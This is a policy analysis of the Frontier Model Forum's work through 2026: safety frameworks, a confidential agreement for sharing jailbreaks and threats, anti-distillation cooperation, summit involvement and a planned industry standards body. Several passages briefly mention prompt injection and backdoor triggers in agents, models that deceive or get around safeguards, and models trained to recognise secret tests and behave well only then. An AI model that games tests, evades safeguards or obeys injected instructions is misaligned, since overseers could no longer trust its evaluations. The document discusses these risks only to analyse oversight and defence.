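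Later developments fit a simpler explanation, that the frameworks have similar chapters because the Seoul commitments required every signatory to describe thresholds, assessments, safeguards and governance. Of the 12 frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum counted in April 2025, six came from companies outside it: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. The Forum gives this count in an introduction that also cites METR's study, the Forum's own brief and a British paper, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* by Buhl, Bucknell and Masterson. A company looking for guidance in 2025 therefore had at least three sources, only one of them from the Forum.

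The same approach spread to China. Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a member of the Forum, sorted models into coloured risk zones in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before making stronger claims, much as the Forum recommends.

By the Forum's count, all six members had published a framework by April 2025, but only six of the other 14 Seoul signatories had. This large difference favours the Forum, but it is a poor measure of the Forum's effect because three members had frameworks before Seoul, and the pledge probably did not yet apply to several of the non-members that had not published one.

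Amazon, Meta and Microsoft completed their frameworks after the Forum's brief on components, and they had been able to discuss drafts with more experienced members for months. The Forum's biosafety group alone met every two months and included outside experts. Such meetings may well have helped, for example by letting Amazon's staff ask Anthropic's staff why Anthropic had set a threshold where it did. The Forum probably influenced frameworks mostly through conversations like these, which leave few public traces.

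If the Forum had strongly shaped its members' practice, their reports on individual models should also have become more alike. In March 2025 the Forum published a brief on which results of biological safety tests developers should publish, share only with trusted experts or keep private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports that three members published that spring on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each contained useful details the others lacked. The Forum's advice was only weeks old, so the comparison is weak evidence about its influence, but it shows that three of the founders still reported the same kind of work differently.

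Outsiders have also begun to compare the frameworks with older standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) finds that they match international risk management standards in some respects and diverge in others. The frameworks contain concrete mechanisms such as capability thresholds, it finds, but only some include external assessments and channels for reporting incidents.

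Legislation could give the Forum's papers more weight. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. The law does not name the Forum, but a developer could reasonably cite the Forum's reports as evidence of that consensus.

### The information-sharing agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement to warn one another about certain dangers. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three categories of information:

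- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including information about the people responsible;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or offensive cyberattacks.

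Unlike writing a safety framework, sharing information requires more than one company. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, but the other company may not find out until someone uses it. Before the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

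The Forum has described how the system works only in outline, most fully in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If a researcher at a member company discovers a new jailbreak, the company decides whether to share it, since the agreement is voluntary. If it does, the information goes confidentially through the Forum's system to the teams that build the relevant defences at other companies. Those teams can test the jailbreak on their own models and fix any weakness they find.

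Recipients may use the information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use it to improve their safeguards, design tests, prepare for incidents or look for intruders. They can also generate artificial training data from it, but only to close a known gap in safety.

These limits are partly a response to antitrust law, which lets rivals cooperate on safety but forbids them to collude. Regular exchanges of confidential information can make collusion easier, or at least make a regulator suspect it. Capabilities of concern are the most delicate category, because a warning that an unreleased model has become good at finding software flaws is useful for safety, but competitors can also learn from it how far ahead the developer is. Under the agreement, they may use the warning to prepare their own tests and defences, but not to plan a product. An outsider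 would find it hard to check whether they comply, because the same senior managers often make both kinds of decision.

The antitrust question came up again in autumn 2026 over a standards body that three of the Forum's founders were planning.

### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of 16 February 2026, states that members had shared information in all three categories, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Such prompts are difficult for every developer, and a shared set of examples could save a lot of duplicated work.

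In May 2026 the Forum went further and wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. Secrecy about individual jailbreaks is justified, since publishing them would help attackers. It would be much safer to publish the number of warnings, how long members took to act on them, or an old case that everyone had since fixed. There is good reason to believe that the system exists and that members use it, but no way to tell whether they exchange something important every week or a few minor findings a year.

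The membership rule is a bigger weakness, because a warning shared only within the Forum does not reach xAI, Mistral or the Chinese developers. Their models may have the same flaw, and an attacker can choose a model that nobody has repaired. The Forum recognises this and intends to try sharing with other frontier companies. If it succeeded, the agreement would be much more valuable to the public.

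Governments are also still outside the system. When the Forum launched in 2023, it promised secure ways for companies and governments to inform one another about risks. Almost three years later, it was only exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", although its members can inform officials separately, and some do.

The Forum is wary of legal duties to report incidents. It distinguishes them from voluntary sharing and warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. It wants lawmakers to define reportable incidents precisely, consult the companies that would have to report, and allow enough time for analysis. Officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may indeed miss the serious one. But a company that learns through the Forum of a serious incident at a rival should not be able to treat that confidential disclosure as a substitute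 for telling the authorities. The Forum acknowledged that reporting and sharing complement each other. Two days after publishing the brief, it presented the same ideas at a workshop of NIST, the American standards agency, and stated in its slides that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

### The copying of models by Chinese developers

The most widely reported use of the Forum's channel has more to do with competition. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of a model through its outputs. The Forum had published an issue brief on distillation on 23 February, a week after its progress update, which did not mention it.

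The technique is common. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites Stanford's Alpaca as an early demonstration that developers can train a cheaper model on the outputs of an existing one. Anyone doing this at scale needs many outputs and can spread the requests across several accounts and providers. Each provider then sees only part of the pattern, so the companies can probably detect more copying together than separately.

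According to a text from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Forum began with safety research and best practices and has since become a channel for coordinated efforts against distillation. That description is fair, although a Chinese university is not a neutral observer of a dispute between American and Chinese companies. The Decoder cites an estimate by US authorities that distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. That estimate covers the companies' losses but not the danger the copies pose to anyone else.

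The companies do have a safety argument. A copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and the people who release it may not care. Meserole relied on a similar concern in his testimony to Congress. The argument is strongest for abilities such as finding software flaws, because a copy without safeguards could help an attacker directly. It is much weaker for skills such as summarising documents or answering customers, though these may be worth just as much money.

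Whether the March 2025 agreement covers this use is also debatable. "Threats" includes unauthorised access, which fits a developer that opens accounts under false names. It fits less well when a paying customer openly collects answers and trains a competing model on them, because the customer had access but broke a rule on using the results. Bloomberg reported that the information passed through the Forum, but the three companies may have made a separate arrangement for sharing it.

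On the available evidence, the companies probably cooperated on this mainly to protect their business, and better safety was a real but smaller benefit. That does not discredit the rest of the exchange, since sharing information about a jailbreak can protect the public whatever else the companies discuss. But the Forum asks outsiders to trust a confidential system on the grounds that its members use it for safety. The Forum could make it easier to trust by publishing how many warnings concern weapons and cyberattacks, and how many concern copying.

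## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: the Forum as the summits turned from safety

In August 2024, the Paris summit looked like a good opportunity for the Forum. All six of its members had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the summit, and the Forum was preparing advice on what such frameworks should contain. In its progress update that month, the Forum wrote that it looked forward "above all" to supporting the summit and the global network of AI safety institutes, which governments had announced in Seoul.

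Others expected Paris to cover similar topics. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British research organisation GovAI, called for progress reports, particularly on the safety frameworks, the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, said that one of the summits' original ambitions was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their frameworks.

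### France and India change the subject

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda. The official statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) emphasised the public interest, digital divides between countries and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes companies and investors looking for business while others held what seemed an entirely separate summit. Some side events dealt with frontier risks, especially the loss of human control over AI. Many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley summit were extremely disappointed with the final declaration.

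India moved further in the same direction. In *From Safety to Impact*, Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt (2026) trace the summits' focus from existential risk at Bletchley to public interest and access to infrastructure in Paris, and describe a decisive shift in New Delhi. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the new focus as diffusion, adoption and development. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration along these lines.

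In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that participants had still discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, "with greater urgency than ever". He complained that none of this reached the official outcome.

### The Forum's public record

A limited search found no record that the Forum attended either summit, spoke there, held an event or issued a statement. The Forum published its brief on thresholds three days before the Paris summit. It released a technical report on advanced cyber risks three days before the New Delhi summit opened on 16 February 2026, and an update on its information-sharing agreement on the opening day. The timing may have been deliberate, but it does not show that the Forum attended either summit.

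This is weak evidence about attendance. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* counts 400 official sessions in New Delhi and more than 250,000 registered participants, so a member of the Forum's staff could easily have joined a panel or met officials without leaving an obvious trace. AI Safety Connect and the consultancy DGA Group also held a side event on how industry could help shape frontier safety practices, which is close to the Forum's purpose. The public invitation, AI Safety Connect's *Shared Responsibility*, does not mention the Forum, but it lists no speakers.

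Some people with a role in the Forum took part in discussions on behalf of their own companies. Michael Sellitto, who represents Anthropic on the Forum's operating board, was among the industry participants at a meeting in New Delhi before the summit. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative Hosts Pre-Summit Dialogue in New Delhi* lists him as Anthropic's head of global affairs, alongside people from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. He may also have raised the Forum's work there.

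The lack of a public statement is stronger evidence, because an organisation that issues one wants people to find it, and the Forum had publicised its part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits. When its director, Meserole, told Congress about its achievements in June 2026, he mentioned information sharing, research funding and work on risk management, but no summit. The Forum may well have sent someone to Paris or New Delhi, but it probably did nothing there that it considered a major achievement.

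### Two founders in Paris

OpenAI and Anthropic each commented publicly on the Paris summit. OpenAI (2025) published its account on 7 February, the same day the Forum published its brief on thresholds. The account began with economic growth, describing OpenAI's French customers, a series of events on the economics of AI and the company's plans for the summit's business day. OpenAI also promised policy proposals for Europe.

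OpenAI then explained how it was meeting its safety commitments. Since Seoul it had published system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards, for GPT-4o, o1, Sora, Operator and o3-mini. The American and British safety institutes had tested o1-preview and o1 under agreements with the company. OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework and expected to publish the new version later that year.

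It did not mention the Forum in this post. It described itself as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, which only governments had endorsed. This minor mistake fits the way companies had come to treat the summits, as meetings where each company answered for itself.

Only OpenAI could give most of this information, since the Forum has no system cards or testing agreements of its own. But the Forum could have compiled a joint report on how its six members had carried out the Seoul commitments. This would have met part of GovAI's request and let governments compare the companies. The Forum does not appear to have published such a report for the summit, although it counted the published frameworks that April.

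Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much less satisfied with Paris. In a statement as the summit ended, he called it a missed opportunity and said that international discussions had to pay more attention to AI's growing security risks. OpenAI had predicted a few days earlier that Paris would be "another important milestone" for responsible AI. Amodei could criticise the French government's summit without anyone else's agreement, but the Forum would have struggled to write a statement that both founding members and the other four members could support. Any text they all accepted would probably have avoided judging the summit.

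### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a new set of company pledges on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), by an American consultancy, names 11 signatories:

- the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- four Indian developers: BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket;
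- Cohere, from Canada.

Another count gives 13 companies, so the total may be slightly higher. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* has a shorter list, without Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI or Mistral, both of which signed the Seoul commitments, although Mistral's chief executive gave a speech at the summit.

One of the companies' two voluntary pledges was to develop better measures of how people use AI across the economy and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027. India's technology ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), wanted evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation" to help governments make policy.

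The other pledge was to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages, cultures and practical settings. Companies and governments would work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, but developers could choose their own tools and methods. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing mechanisms such as the G7 Hiroshima process's reporting framework.

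These pledges could be useful. Governments know little about how workers use AI, and a model that performs well in English may work poorly in Hindi or Tamil. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements on safety. But on the available accounts, neither pledge requires a company to look for dangerous capabilities, set a threshold or hold back a model.

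The Forum had no visible role in the pledge on economic data, and it has no programme on jobs or productivity. Individual members had already worked on the subject. Simanjuntak (2026), for example, cites Microsoft research showing that AI adoption had grown almost twice as fast in the richer countries of the Global North as in the Global South.

Testing is one of the Forum's main subjects, so the pledge on languages is closer to its work. But the Forum is mostly interested in dangerous capabilities, while the Indian government wanted to know whether AI worked well for more people. Here, too, a member was already acting on its own, as Anthropic had partnered with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI on evaluations relevant to India.

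### Did the Forum have anything to offer the hosts?

One explanation for the Forum's low profile is that it focused narrowly on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, which neither host put at the centre of its summit. The founders' original objective of supporting the use of AI for social problems would have suited New Delhi well, but the Forum had dropped it.

The hosts also wanted investment, which the Forum, with an income of $3 million a year, could not provide. They therefore had more reason to invite companies. Microsoft said at the New Delhi summit that it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. Google confirmed its plan for a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam, while Anthropic opened its first Indian office and OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new data centre business. Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired a meeting of chief executives.

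The Forum's remit explains why it was not prominent at these summits, but not why it apparently said nothing when it could have contributed. One of India's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the summit's results included a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices for secure and reliable systems. The Forum produces this sort of guidance. It could also have suggested extending the work on languages to safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language its developer has tested less. The deadline for the safety frameworks gave the Forum an even better opportunity in Paris.

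Public appearances at a summit can also give a misleading picture of cooperation between companies. Axios (2026) reported that when Modi prompted a line of executives to raise their hands together on stage, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were the only two who did not join hands. Less than seven weeks later, Bloomberg reported that their companies were working together through the Forum to counter the copying of their models.

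### The Forum's work with American agencies

The other explanation is that the Forum's work had moved to safety institutes and national authorities. The Forum did keep working with them. It had joined the American AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, and it sent the US government detailed advice before and after the Paris summit.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), submitted to the institute that December, concerned specialised AI models for chemistry and biology. A general-purpose model might help an inexperienced person use a specialised one, or use it without human help, so the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. The Forum recommended first working out realistic ways this could lead to harm, then running the kind of bottleneck tests it later described in its technical reports. It also called the network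 of safety institutes "uniquely positioned" to help set norms for reporting biological test results.

A month after Paris, the Forum responded to the White House science office's consultation on a national AI plan. Its *FMF Response* (2025) urged the United States to strengthen its coordination with the British institute and similar foreign bodies. It also supported voluntary testing by government experts before and after a model's release, because the government has weapons intelligence that companies lack.

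This was probably the Forum's clearest public attempt to keep its promise to the network. Michael Kratsios, who heads the same White House office, later told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected centralised global oversight of AI. Testing institutes can cooperate without such oversight, so his speech did not necessarily contradict the Forum's advice.

The Forum also adjusted its language. In December 2024 it described its purpose as the "safe" development of frontier AI. In the March response, written for the new Trump administration, it used "secure" instead. It returned to "safe" in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), on a planned American standard for testing and validating AI systems. It could presumably have presented its work differently to the French and Indian governments as well.

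AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, became another subject of this work. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), asked for advice on making them secure. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), sent on 9 March, just over two weeks after the New Delhi summit, identified four main concerns:

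1. An agent may take harmful or forbidden actions, often because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.
2. It may reveal private data as it moves between tools and sources.
3. Someone may tamper with the model's training so that harmful behaviour appears only after a particular trigger.
4. The organisation using the agent may set it up badly, for instance by giving it too much access.

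The Forum considered prompt injection unsolved and asked CAISI to support realistic tests and repeatable ways to measure how well agents resist it. On 3 June it published a brief on security practices for agents, and Meserole drew on this work when he testified to Congress the next day. He warned that an attacker is more likely to obtain private data if an agent can read that data, receives material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. For riskier uses, he suggested that no agent should have all three abilities, although such limits make agents less useful.

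This is practical advice on a current problem, but it does not show that the Forum had much influence on policy. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), more than 80 respondents filed substantive comments on what appears to be the same request. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each responded separately to the White House consultation in 2025. Officials could therefore read the members' own views as well as the Forum's, and nothing in the public record shows that they changed a decision because of the Forum.

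Before Seoul, the Forum was already dealing with the American institute while also taking part in the summits. It seems to have since continued its work with the institute and let its summit participation lapse. This explains its low profile better than a lack of anything to offer, although its public submissions went to American agencies and its support for the wider network consisted mainly of recommendations to those agencies.

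The members kept their own arrangements with the same agencies. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which did not belong to the Forum, an announcement cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so all four of the Forum's founders had now made such arrangements. A month after the announcement, Meserole told Congress that many developers had their own voluntary channels to the government.

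## The standards body planned in 2026

By the summer of 2026, all four of the Forum's founders had agreements to let American government experts test their models, but these gave them little protection from sudden official decisions. In June, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model publicly in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

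Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call", and in July he proposed a permanent body to test new models. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a version of his idea. They already had the Forum to develop common standards, but it had neither the money nor the authority to do what Hassabis proposed.

### Hassabis's proposal

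On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body for the most capable models. It would work in four steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not it is open. Weaker models are exempt.
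2. The developer voluntarily shares its frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body works with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities, for example in cybersecurity and biology. It may also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
4. Once these tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

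The body would first develop its tests in consultation with the companies, then write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Industry would probably pay most of the cost, which would be high because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power and the companies compete for the same experts. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with a majority of independent members and to answer to the US government.

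He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, but he did not explain who would decide whether it was needed, or on what evidence. The voluntary stage has a similar gap, since a company could apparently still release a model that did badly.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI companies, had recommended to the US Senate in 2023 that AI be tested before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he welcomed the proposal and called the FINRA model excellent, provided that the body was transparent and independent. A commenter on his post pointed out that transparency has a drawback. If developers know the tests in advance, they can train a model to recognise them and behave well, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Secret tests avoid this problem but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the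 body is fair.

### What is confirmed

OpenAI has said the most about the three companies' work. In a post on 9 September, it promised to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers, with or without government support. On 15 September, an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that discussions with Anthropic and Google had been going on since Hassabis published his proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the news agency AFP also attributes news of the planned standards body to OpenAI.

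Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond to questions about the talks, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Hassabis had written the original proposal, and on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, and to slow development of the most advanced models. Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the essay. Unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* said the talks had started before the essay appeared, which fits OpenAI's account.

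Most of what is known about the current design comes from one report based on anonymous sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Other outlets soon repeated the story but did not independently confirm it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, states that The Next Web had not verified it.

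The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises its planned tasks:

- to support outside organisations that test models before release;
- to set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- to define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice;
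- to set qualifications for the independent auditors who examine models and companies.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does, but some members thought it lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

The people the group had considered for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, was on the shortlist for chair. Paul Christiano, who already advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, was a possible scientific adviser. His two roles show how hard it may be to find leading experts without ties to a developer. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the group had not yet approached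 some of the people on its list.

No company or established news outlet appears to have confirmed a launch by early December 2026. SAFA is still best regarded as a plan, and its name, members and powers may change.

### FINRA without the regulator

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI originally wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who had both questioned new AI regulation. The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections, and the companies proceeded on their own. Some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

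The companies have kept FINRA as their model, but SAFA would be very different without a public regulator. FINRA is private and funded by its member firms, but federal law gives it much of its power. Securities firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so a broker who dislikes a FINRA decision cannot simply leave and carry on with the same business. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

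An AI developer could leave SAFA, or never join, and release its models as before. No public authority would review SAFA's rules or hear a competitor's complaint about unfair treatment. Stan notes that the reports describe no enforcement powers. SAFA could perhaps publish a bad result or expel a member, which might matter to a company's customers and insurers, but neither penalty would keep a dangerous model off the market.

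The last step of Hassabis's proposal dealt with this problem by setting a requirement for access to the American market, which a developer would not want to lose. Only a government can impose that requirement.

### What SAFA could do that the Forum cannot

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publishes advice but tests no models | Tests models together with federal agencies | Supports outside testers and may test models itself |
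| Incidents | Passes voluntary warnings between members | Works with developers on serious flaws found after release | Sets guidelines for reporting |
| Auditors | Describes current practice | Encourages independent auditors | Sets their qualifications |
| Binding rules | Conditions for joining | Compulsory tests after a voluntary stage | Not reported |
| Penalties | No procedure described | No deployment in the US for models that fail | Not reported |
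| Public oversight | None | US government | None at the start |
| Board | One representative per member | Majority of independent members | Not reported |

SAFA would overlap most with the Forum in its work on voluntary commitments. The Forum's technical reports only recommend practices, whereas SAFA could give definite answers to questions left open since Bletchley Park, such as how early outside testers need access to a model. Following those answers would still be voluntary for the companies.

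The body's role in certifying auditors would be new. A company can currently appoint almost anyone to assess its models and call the result independent. Common qualifications would make this harder, but even a well-qualified auditor who depends on a few large companies for work may hesitate to criticise them.

The founders could have given these tasks to the Forum. American trade associations often set standards and run certification schemes, so the Forum's legal form was not a serious obstacle. Money was a bigger obstacle, because the Forum's small income could not pay for large-scale testing. Meta's membership may have been another, since Meta has a seat on the Forum's operating board and its chief executive had opposed the White House plan. A new body lets the three companies proceed without Meta's agreement and start with a more independent board if they choose.

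According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers will probably not be in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reach its thresholds. The membership rules are undecided. 李, Stan and Asianet Newsable do not explain why Microsoft, the Forum's other founder, is not one of the planners, and they do not discuss Amazon's place or what would happen to the Forum. The Forum could continue its research and confidential exchange of warnings while SAFA sets standards, but then two industry bodies would be giving advice on much the same tests.

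李 also quotes a person once involved in the Forum's work, who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The criticism has some weight, since three of the Forum's founders were planning another standards body only three years after the Forum's launch.

### The charge of a cartel

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He published the accusation on 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, so he was responding more to Amodei's essay and similar proposals than to any design for SAFA. Gomez agreed that AI needed guardrails. He objected to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for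 AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Cohere has a commercial interest here, but it does not oppose safety commitments in general. It signed the company pledges in both Seoul and New Delhi.

The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that Hassabis avoided the charge of regulatory capture (the use of regulation by established companies to hold back competitors) by exempting models below the frontier. This is only a partial answer, because a small developer that caught up would face tests that its largest competitors had helped to write. A 30-day release delay could also hurt that developer more than Google, which has other income. A majority of independent board members would do more to meet Gomez's objection, provided that the founding companies could not choose or remove them at will.

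"Cartel" is too strong a word for SAFA's reported tasks. A cartel fixes prices or restricts supply, and common tests alone do neither. Hassabis's proposal included a coordinated slowdown, which would restrict supply, but the accounts of SAFA do not list one among its planned tasks.

American antitrust law also treats these activities differently. Amodei wanted the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, because he thought competitors needed permission to coordinate a slower pace. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, saw no need for a waiver for the three companies' safety work. Several antitrust experts told Reuters that the law already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks, and pointed to earlier official guidance permitting them to share information on cybersecurity. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because discussing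 how to test a model carries much less legal risk than agreeing when to build the next one.

On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would create barriers for new competitors and said this sounded like "moat digging". He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes the phrase to the administration and describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei had publicly requested.

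Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because the combination would let large companies influence the rules and protect them from one of the main legal checks on that influence. But it counts more against a waiver than against SAFA, which OpenAI at least is prepared to build without one.

Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow AI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Several executives' support for the same essay is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A joint organisation that set the pace of development would be much stronger evidence, so the companies have a good legal reason to keep SAFA away from that subject.

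The lack of federal oversight also weakens the companies' legal position. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them. SAFA would have no such supervisor, so it could not use this argument if a competitor claimed that its standards were designed to exclude rivals.

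Congress may provide some protection for information sharing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would probably be more useful to the Forum, whose members already exchange such warnings, than to SAFA. As described, it does not cover joint standards or a slowdown.

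### Would self-regulation displace law?

SAFA's critics also include Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, formerly of Meta, who criticized the industry's attempts to police itself. Consumer advocates raised a similar objection to the Forum in 2023.

OpenAI's reply is more substantial than the one the founders gave then. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists the requirements the company wanted: common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also supported four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane said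 any industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory safeguards. Amodei has called for a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

These statements make it hard to argue that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning SAFA simply to avoid regulation. But SAFA could still delay regulation, whatever the companies intend, because officials decide how to use what they build. The White House insisted on industry consensus first, which gave companies that oppose new rules an easy way to delay them. A working standards body would also give Congress an excuse to wait, even if its founders kept asking for a law.

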